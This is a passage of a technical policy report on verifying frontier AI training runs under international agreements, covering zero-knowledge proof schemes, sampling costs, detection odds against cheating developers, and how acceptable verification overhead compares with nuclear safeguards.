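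Provers would have to become a thousand times more efficient than the best inference systems for proving every step to cost no more than a tenth of the training. The alternative is to commit to the whole run and prove only randomly chosen steps, as the earlier system VeriML did for much simpler models.

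## Could one scheme verify a whole frontier training run?

The most complete published plan, from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, combines deterministic training, hashes, network taps and zero-knowledge proofs of random samples. Nobody has built it, but they estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of the reference run, plus about $326,000 (0.33%) for the proofs. They also estimate that a proof takes about two million times as much chip time as the training computation it covers, so the proofs are affordable only because they cover very little of the run.

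### The procedure

1. Before training, the prover publishes one hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the initial weights. The specification lists every operation in a training step, including the order in which the chips add numbers. It stays secret.
2. The verifier picks random texts from the dataset. The prover runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification.
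3. The prover trains deterministically. At every step it publishes Merkle roots of six tensors per layer and links them in a chain of hashes, so it can't change an earlier entry later.
4. Independent devices hash the traffic between servers. Without them, the prover could publish a consistent record of a computation that never took place.
5. The verifier commits to a secret random number before training and reveals it once the record is complete. This number determines which steps, layers and entries the prover must prove.
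6. The prover reruns the chosen steps from stored weights and proves that the sampled entries are correct.

Each proof can also include a running total of operations and show that the total is still below a declared limit, which adds almost no overhead.

The proofs come from a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), a system that can prove it ran a given program correctly on private data. The program's code is public. It only checks numbers that the prover's GPUs have recalculated and doesn't repeat the training.

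### One entry, from challenge to proof

Almost all of the checking program's work is multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a running total. Emulating this operation in ordinary zkVM software takes about 1,000 processor cycles. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a built-in circuit for it that needs about 90 constraints.

The circuit treats each floating-point number as three whole numbers, which represent its sign, exponent and significant digits. Suppose the chip multiplies 12 by 2.5, or 1.5 × 2³ by 1.25 × 2¹. With eight significant bits, 1.5 and 1.25 are stored as 192 and 160. The circuit checks that 192 × 160 = 30,720 and that the exponents add up to 4. Together, these represent 1.875 × 2⁴, or 30. Checking the multiplication takes 30 to 50 constraints. Another 40 to 60 check that the chip lined up the product with the 32-bit running total, added the two and rounded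 correctly.

This circuit adds one product at a time and rounds to the nearest value. Nvidia's matrix units instead add several products at once and cut off digits, behavior that Cankaya's emulator had to reproduce. A circuit whose arithmetic differed from the chip's would reject honest work, so each type of chip needs its own version, and the figure for that version could differ from 90.

The researchers illustrate a whole proof with a small network of two layers, each on its own server. Suppose the verifier draws one output of the first layer, and the layer is 1,024 numbers wide:

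1. The prover reruns the step and gives the zkVM the 1,024 inputs, the 1,024 weights and the output.
2. The program checks the Merkle paths that tie these numbers to the roots published earlier.
3. It verifies the 1,024 multiplications and additions in order, using about 92,000 constraints. The result must match the recorded output bit for bit.
4. It looks up the activation function's result in a table of all 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs, which takes about 15 constraints.
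5. That result went to the second server, so the program also checks that the same number appears at the right place in the traffic that the independent device hashed.
6. The verifier receives a proof of about 200 KB, checks it in milliseconds and never sees the numbers.

In the reference model, many products are 16,384 numbers wide, so step 3 takes about 1.5 million constraints per entry. The traffic check applies only to numbers that crossed the network, and it adds another two million constraints if the device hashed the data in 16 KB pieces.

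### Rebuilding the estimate

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues posted their figures on 3 June 2026. A later citation gives the preprint a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*, so a revised version may contain different figures.

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from determinism | 1.6% to 8.2% | measured on a 7-billion-parameter model, assumed for the reference run |
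| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5% to 1.5% | assumed for an optimised kernel |
| Storing the last 100 steps' weights | under 0.1% | derived |
| Total training overhead | about 2% to 10% | derived |
| Constraints per multiplication and addition | 90 | assumed, within a range of 50 to 150 |
| Proving speed per GPU | 1 million constraints a second | assumed |
| Price of a GPU-hour | $2 | assumed |
| Constraints in a full-step proof | 26 trillion | derived |
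| Price of a full-step proof | $14,000 | derived |
| Price of all proofs | $326,000 | derived from an assumed mix |

The only measured figure in the total is the slowdown from determinism. With the 1.6% to 3.3% reported for a simple hashing kernel, the total would be 3.2% to 11.5%. Splitting matrix products across chips could add another 6% to 10% if the chips can't overlap the slower communication with other work.

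*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a working system with a similar purpose, but it was slower. The system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much thinner matrix after every update, hashes the result, and replays randomly chosen steps. Training a 2-billion-parameter model this way took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The fast version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the prover's machine, and it assumes the prover can't forge that program. This assumption is risky if the prover is a state.

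For each weight matrix in a layer, the verifier draws 4,605 entries from each of three products, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and the prover must prove those entries. This takes 89 billion constraints for the three feed-forward matrices and 45 billion for attention's four weight matrices. Attention itself adds 50 billion and the activation function 26 billion, for a total of 210 billion per layer. All 126 layers take 26 trillion constraints, which would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours.

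Most of the proposed checks are much smaller:

| What the prover must prove | Price each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

But the "full step" in this calculation has only 2,048 tokens, while a step of the reference run has 16 million, about 8,000 times as many. The difference matters most for the weight gradients, because each entry is a sum with one product per token. Proving one such entry for the whole step would take 1.4 billion constraints. At 4,605 entries per matrix, proving a single full step would cost about $3.3 million, and ten such proofs would cost a third as much as the training run.

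The prover could avoid most of this by committing to partial gradients for smaller groups of tokens, then proving a sample of those and a sample of the additions that combine them. That would require more hashing than the estimate includes.

### What the samples save

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as roughly five orders of magnitude below the existing estimate of 500,000 times, but that estimate is for proving the whole run. The cost of one proof gives a fairer comparison. An H100 needs about 12 seconds to train the reference model on 2,048 tokens. The full-step proof for those tokens takes about 7,200 GPU-hours, roughly two million times as long, and checks only sampled entries. Checking every entry of the weight-matrix products would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ constraints, or 18 billion times as long as the training. (The preprint's own count is 5.5 × 10¹⁸, about 25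 times more than the layer sizes imply.)

The best inference provers can prove a whole forward pass with about 100 times the computation of the pass itself, because they use sumcheck on exact 8-bit matrix products. This design instead proves each 16-bit multiplication and the rounding of each 32-bit addition. That takes more computation, but the proof covers the calculation that the developer's chips actually performed.

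Verification could probably be made cheaper. The assumed proving speed is that of a general-purpose zkVM, and the researchers warn that it may be optimistic for these circuits. But Sable, the integer prover, commits to about four billion numbers a second on an H100. Although constraints and committed numbers are different units, the gap suggests that a specialised prover could be much faster. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also hope to reduce the 90 constraints to between 30 and 50. A version of sumcheck that tolerates rounding could cut the main proof cost by a factor of 10 to 100, if someone solves its security problems.

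### What a careful cheat would risk

As with sampled steps, checking 4,605 random entries per matrix product would almost certainly catch a prover who altered 1% of the entries, but would usually miss one who altered 0.01%. Catching a 0.1% change as reliably as a 1% change would require checking 46,052 entries, and the proof would cost about ten times as much.

The check on attention is weaker. Recalculating one attention output requires repeating the attention over the whole text, so the verifier samples only 500 entries. A prover who altered 1% of all entries would escape detection 0.7% of the time, and one who altered 0.1% would escape 61% of the time.

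A small forgery doesn't cause errors elsewhere that the proof could catch, because the later layers compute correctly from the altered numbers. One feed-forward matrix in the reference model has 872 million weights, so altering 0.01% of its gradient would let the prover push about 87,000 of them in a chosen direction at that step.

The prover can also cheat on only a few steps. The table gives the chance that a full-step proof checks at least one forged step in the reference run, using the preprint's cost figures for 2,048 tokens.

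| Steps forged | 10 proofs ($140,000) | 1,000 proofs ($14 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |
| Ten steps | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| One step | 0.0009% | 0.09% |

The preprint's security example assumes 1,000 sampled steps, but its budget covers only ten full-step proofs. The smaller checks partly make up for this. If every operation in a forged step is wrong, any check of that step can expose it, so the $326,000 mix would almost certainly catch a prover who forged 1% of the steps. If the prover forged only ten steps, the mix would miss them all about 91% of the time. And if the prover forged 1% of the steps but altered only one of the 2,646 weight-matrix products in each, the mix would include an altered product about 17% of the time.

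A cap on computing is much easier to enforce, because exceeding it by a wide margin changes the whole run. A larger model wouldn't match the committed weights or gradients. Extra training steps would produce more exchanges between servers than the published record shows. Extra data wouldn't be in the committed dataset, so two random checks of the input would catch a tenfold excess 99% of the time, and seven would catch a doubling about as often. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving a run stayed under such a cap would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

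That price doesn't include the cost of preventing one simple way to cheat. The prover could start from weights already trained in an undeclared run, and the first proof would still pass, because it shows only that training proceeded correctly from the committed weights. Shavit's rule that initial weights must come from a short random seed would prevent this, but the researchers leave proof of the weights' origin to a later version.

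### Models and traffic outside the design

The design covers only dense pre-training. A mixture-of-experts model selects which weights to use for each token during training, so the prover would also have to commit to those selections and prove that they were the highest-scoring experts. The cost would depend on the number of weights used per token, not the total number. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not yet chosen a sampling method for such models, so they give no cost estimate.

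Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into such a scheme because the model generates much of its own training data. The prover would have to commit to the random seeds for the model's outputs, prove that the model produced them, and prove how they were scored. The researchers suggest starting with maths and coding tasks, where answers can be checked against a fixed rule. If another model does the scoring, the verifier needs a record of that model's training too.

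Network taps would also reveal less about reinforcement learning, because generating and scoring attempts is mostly inference, which needs little communication between servers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that generates attempts on the inspected 95% of its chips and calculates the weight updates on the other 5%, which are in secret data centres. Counting gradient exchanges at the inspected site would not reveal that training.

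Even in dense pre-training, the taps capture only traffic between servers. Most frontier runs split matrix products among the chips inside a server, and the taps do not capture those exchanges. Eight H100s together have 640 GB of memory, enough to train a model with tens of billions of parameters without sending anything to another server. Sharing those chips with another job would slow the declared run, but the taps would not capture the other job's traffic.

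Nvidia's confidential computing can't yet hash this internal traffic at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues mention proposals for small chips that monitor a GPU's memory traffic, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom hardware for verification to take six to ten years.

### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

The preprint says that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation in the backward pass, for a model with at least a million parameters. That is wrong as stated, because two systems have handled networks with about ten million parameters. One is zkDL, which Sun and colleagues presented as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. The other is Kaizen, from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). The preprint itself describes zkDL as covering models with tens of millions of parameters.

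Its detailed list of open problems includes the narrower claim that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. None of the earlier systems contradicts this, because all three used finite-field versions of the calculation. In addition, zkDL and Kaizen worked on other kinds of network, and VeriLoRA trained only a small add-on to a language model.

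The proposed test is to prove the gradients of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with at least a million parameters, and have them match the GPU's bit for bit. The earlier systems make success more likely because they show that proofs can handle the structure of the backward pass, but they don't show that a zkVM can reproduce the GPU's rounding at an acceptable cost.

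### The 36-month estimate

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. They list 13 open problems and consider three of them critical:

- **Proving backpropagation in GPU arithmetic.** This is the riskiest, because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.
- **Faster deterministic attention.** They want the backward pass of attention to run less than 5% slower than normal on texts of at least 8,192 tokens. They put the current slowdown at 23% to 82%, depending on the length of the text.
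- **Matching network traffic to tensors.** Nvidia's communication software would need a fixed, documented format, either through a modified version, an extra layer that re-encodes the data, or an official mode from Nvidia.

Silent hardware errors are a further problem. The researchers estimate that chips make one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so the reference run, at about 26 million GPU-hours, would have had between 260 and 2,600. An error changes the Merkle root, and the prover can't reproduce that root by rerunning the step correctly. If each error spoiled one step and the verifier drew 1,000 whole steps, an honest prover would fail on anywhere from none to a few of them. If the verifier forgave such failures, a dishonest prover could blame its own failures on hardware.

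Verification of training is also at an early stage in the wider field. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes proving which model is running as tractable with current methods, but lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

Wang, one of the preprint's three authors, is working on the theory with a grant. In the grant application, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (Manifund, 2026), Wang says the most likely failure is finding only protocols that are either too expensive or open to attack. Another proposal, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, also starts with network taps and random samples, but its main plan is to check the samples in a facility with no outside connections. Zero-knowledge proofs are the backup, in case they mature enough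 to become the better option.

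## How much overhead could an international agreement bear?

The few numerical limits on overhead in proposals for AI verification lie between 1% and 10%, and they are assumptions rather than derived values. If a developer's computing power doubles every nine months, a 5% slowdown sets it back by about 19 days. Whether a state would accept that delay probably depends on whether its rivals face the same slowdown.

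### Limits in the proposals

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the clearest limit on how much verification should slow a training run. They want the overhead to stay in single-digit percentages, low enough to be "economically rational" for a frontier developer, but they don't calculate the overhead at which it would stop being rational. Their estimate for their own scheme, 2% to 10%, roughly fits this limit.

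In the working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya also assumes that governments and companies will accept a system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya invites readers to challenge this assumption. The limit is stricter than it looks because the cost of the monitoring equipment is spread over years of use. At $30,000 each, the reference run's chips would cost about $490 million, so the 10% limit allows $49 million. If the monitoring equipment lasts five years, the 67-day run's share is $1.8 million, or 1.8% of the cost of the run. A 5% slowdown would satisfy Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, but it would cost nearly three times the $1.8 million that Cankaya's upper limit allows for the run.

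Other proposals treat cost more generally. Shavit wants to limit both hardware changes and the continuing costs to each side, and thinks developers would accept 1% overhead much more readily than 20%. Baker and colleagues weigh cost against effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security and speed of setup. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would cap training runs and track AI chips. They think its verification would be technically sufficient today but governments lack the political will.

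Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, leave the limit on overhead to negotiation. They ask how much money, security and computing speed each state would give up, and how much delay it would accept, for a little more certainty. With random reruns, negotiators could estimate what that certainty would cost in money. A sample of 3,200 steps costs $280,000 and usually catches a forgery of 0.1% of the reference run. Catching a forgery of 0.01% as reliably would require a sample ten times larger.

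Existing law provides little evidence of how much overhead developers would tolerate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, relied on self-reporting for its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and that the EU's AI Act still relies on it for its own threshold. Neither required developers to slow training so that someone else could check it.

### What the percentages mean in time and money

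Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every nine months, about as fast as the computing power of newly sold chips has grown since 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate of October 2026. An overhead then sets the developer back by

9 months × log₂(1 + overhead).

For a 5% overhead, the delay is 9 × 0.07, or 0.63 months, so the developer can do as much useful work as it could have done 19 days earlier without verification. The table compares this delay with the direct effect on the reference run.

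| Overhead | Delay in computing growth | Added training time | Added cost | Added electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 16 hours | $1 million | 0.4 GWh |
| 5% | 19 days | 3.4 days | $5 million | 1.8 GWh |
| 10% | 38 days | 6.7 days | $10 million | 3.7 GWh |
| Twice as long | 9 months | 67 days | $100 million | 37 GWh |
| 1,000 times as long | 7.5 years | 183 years | $100 billion | 37,000 GWh |

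The electricity figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the whole reference run would cost about $3 million, so most of the cost of a slowdown comes from occupying the chips for longer. A 5% overhead would add five days and $50 million to a billion-dollar run lasting 100 days. It would also add 18 GWh of electricity use if electricity made up the same share of the cost as in the reference run.

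The two measures of delay shouldn't be added together, because the added training time applies to one run of a fixed size, while the delay in computing growth applies to a developer whose whole operation becomes 5% less productive. If the overhead stays at 5% and growth continues at the same rate, the developer stays 19 days behind rather than falling further behind each year.

The same percentage overhead is a larger disadvantage when computing power grows more slowly, because it takes longer to make up. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, faster than chip sales. At that fivefold rate, making up a 5% overhead takes only 11 days. If computing power doubled every two years instead, it would take 51 days.

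### Who slows down and who pays

An equal percentage overhead leaves the gap between two rivals unchanged, provided their computing power grows at the same rate. A country that is six months ahead stays six months ahead if both lose 19 days. But if the leader's overhead is 8% and the follower's is 2%, the lead shrinks by about 23 days. Both countries also lose ground to any country outside the agreement.

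The same rules could easily impose different overheads on different countries. Harack and colleagues note that only fairly new chips support confidential computing, so a country with older chips might have to replace them or use another method. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Spread over five years, that is about 18% of the cost of using the chips at the reference run's rate of $3.80 per chip-hour.

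Some costs don't slow the developer. A verifier or common fund could pay for inspectors, the trusted cluster that reruns samples, or cryptographic proofs produced on separate machines. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides help build and monitor a data centre in a neutral country. If countries also put some of their ordinary AI work there, inspectors would have fewer sites to monitor, and the checks could run on neighbouring machines.

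A developer can also make up for a slowdown by buying more chips. Offsetting a 5% slowdown of the reference run would take about 820 more H100s, or $25 million at $30,000 each, and the developer could use them for later runs too. This isn't possible if manufacturers have sold out or export controls block the purchase. A state that can't buy more chips may care much more about a 5% slowdown than about an equivalent expense.

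Who pays also affects how much checking takes place. If the prover pays for every check, the verifier has little reason to limit its requests, and could use them to slow a rival. If the verifier pays, it may save money by checking too little. A fixed yearly allowance of checks would avoid some of these problems. The nuclear arms treaty New START, for example, allowed the United States and Russia each to make up to 18 on-site inspections a year.

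### When the result has to arrive

Once a developer has finished training a forbidden model, it can hide copies of the weights from inspectors. Shavit notes that others could then run the model on consumer chips. A verification result that arrives after training can still justify a penalty, but it is too late to prevent the model from being built.

Shavit's system is designed to detect violations from the past few months, which could be too slow to stop a 67-day run. Suppose an agreement caps training at the size of the reference run, and a developer keeps training past the cap. If the verifier takes 14 days to notice, the developer can exceed the cap by 21%. If it takes a year, the developer can use the same cluster for more than five further runs of that size.

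Harack and colleagues point out that the verifier generally wants quick results, while the prover may prefer to hold back sensitive records until they are less useful to a rival.

Verifying faster requires more chips, even if the total amount of computing stays the same. A trusted cluster that checks each week's samples over the following week can run continuously. To finish the same checks in one day, it would need seven times as many chips, which would be idle for the other six days unless the verifier had other work for them.

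An agreement could instead forbid deployment until the checks are complete. A one-week wait sets the developer back by about as much as a permanent 1.8% overhead, by the growth measure above. A method that adds nothing to training but takes a month to produce a result could therefore delay a state more than a 5% slowdown would. The wait would not prevent secret use inside the developer's own data centres unless the verifier monitored those too.

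### False alarms

Even a small rate of false alarms can cost more than the checks. Suppose the verifier reruns 3,200 steps of the reference run, and a legitimate step fails its check one time in 1,000 because of a hardware fault or a bug. The verifier should expect about three false alarms. If each one stops the cluster for a day, the stoppages cost about $4.8 million in total, 17 times as much as the reruns.

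Repeating each failed check would remove most false alarms caused by random faults. If failures are independent, the chance that an honest step fails twice is one in a million, and the chance of any false alarm during the run falls to about 0.3%. But a software bug might produce the same wrong answer both times, so the parties would still need a way to investigate repeated failures.

Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if states treated every technical fault as cheating, and cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as an example of acting on ambiguous evidence. But forgiving every fault would protect cheats. Cankaya therefore proposes testing the system in advance to learn which faults are normal, then agreeing on an investigation procedure that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

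Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed if necessary by a focused investigation or more intrusive checks. Pausing a cluster or imposing a partial penalty would come later. Most false alarms would then cause little disruption, but each extra stage would give a real violator more time.

### Waiting for new hardware

A method with a low running cost may still be a poor choice if it takes years to install. Harack and colleagues think new features inside AI chips would take at least a few years, while devices outside the chips might take several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that developers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Cankaya wants a system that states can deploy within weeks or months.

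If the computing power sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow 16-fold during the 36 months that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow for their proof of concept, and 256-fold in six years, the shortest time they expect custom verification chips to take. States would lack these methods during the period when they might most want an agreement.

Rapid growth would help a new feature spread quickly once it is ready. At the same growth rate, about half of all the computing power ever sold is less than nine months old. If every new chip included the feature, half of the total would have it after nine months and seven-eighths after 27 months, assuming no one retired older chips. Most of the wait would therefore come from designing, testing and manufacturing the chips.

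Delays in opening a data centre are also expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its value. If the loss is proportional to the delay, a three-month wait for verification equipment would cost about $125 million. An agreement could avoid much of this loss by letting a site open with inspectors and cameras while it waits for the equipment.

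### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its regular budget for this work was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s. The world's reactors generate about 2,600 TWh a year, worth €130 billion at €50 per megawatt-hour, so the IAEA's checks cost about 0.1% of the electricity's value. That figure excludes what operators spend on keeping records and hosting inspectors.

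At one dollar to the euro, the same budget could pay to rerun 1% of $15 billion worth of training each year. States already pay for a common fund of that size, so one is possible. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares nuclear and AI verification tool by tool and argues that the nuclear system can help guide the design of AI verification.

Nuclear safeguards mostly track physical material, which inspectors can weigh, seal and film without slowing a reactor. Checking how a model was trained requires evidence about a computation whose data and results are secret. Deterministic training and hashing add overhead to the computation itself, and that overhead grows with the amount of computing.

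The time limits differ too. The IAEA aims to detect diversion within a month if the material is ready for weapons use, and within a year if it needs much more processing. A month is nearly half of the reference run. A country can sometimes recover nuclear material it has lost track of, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a model.

The nuclear system also places unequal burdens on its members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily. An AI agreement would have to bind the most powerful states, since they have most of the chips.

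A low cost doesn't guarantee that states will agree to verification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a verification system. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a special inspection of a suspected violator, but none ever has.

### Paying more, or inspecting instead

If an agreement prevented a catastrophe, even a large overhead would be worth paying. A 10% overhead on ten $1 billion training runs a year would cost $1 billion. That would pay for itself if the agreement reduced the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points. Cankaya writes that it would be sensible to "pay huge costs" to avoid risks such as losing control of AI, though the working paper aims for an overhead of less than 10%.

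A treaty that limits training would also make some overhead less important. A developer with ten times as many chips as the reference run used could finish a run of that size in about a week. If the treaty allowed no larger runs, a twofold overhead would add only another week. The chips would still have other uses, such as answering customers' requests, but computing power would no longer limit the size of the model.

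Each state pays its own costs, but everyone shares the benefits of avoiding a disaster. Baker and colleagues report that US and Chinese lawmakers both appeared to retreat from stricter AI rules because they feared falling behind. Even a small overhead could strengthen that fear if the other side seemed likely to avoid it.

Once a state has joined, the overhead is a weak reason to cheat. Skipping a 5% overhead on a billion-dollar run saves $50 million. If the chance of detection is 96%, a penalty worth slightly more than $52 million removes the expected gain. A secret military advantage could be worth far more than the savings, and the verifier would have to deter cheating for that advantage even if verification cost nothing. A high overhead is more likely to lead a state to stay out of the agreement or leave openly than to cheat.

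Inspections could avoid much of the overhead. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centres can often replace technical methods that aren't ready. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Another paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), covers methods that need little or no access to the other country.

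Inspectors could cost very little per chip. At an assumed $500,000 a year for each inspector, including travel and support, Shavit's 232 inspectors for ten million chips would cost $116 million a year, or less than $12 per chip. Using an H100 for a year costs about $33,000 at the reference run's rate, so the inspectors would add about 0.035%. Logging and the computers that analyse the results would cost extra.

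Baker and colleagues also suggest interviews, intelligence work and protected channels for whistleblowers. Meta's paper on Llama 3 names 529 contributors, so hiding a similar project would require many people to keep quiet. But a state could use a small, carefully watched team, and AI that automates more of the research would make such a team easier to assemble.

Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links but only enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text. These groups could still answer users' requests but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables and monitor the site, but they wouldn't need to see the code.

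These lower-overhead methods work best for rules about where chips are and how much training they do. Cankaya thinks an agreement will also need rules about which models a developer may run and what it may use them for, and that the total number of operations reveals too little to enforce such rules. Counting chips can't show whether a developer trained on banned documents or used an approved model for a forbidden task. To enforce those rules, a state would have to accept some computing overhead or rely on people to report violations.
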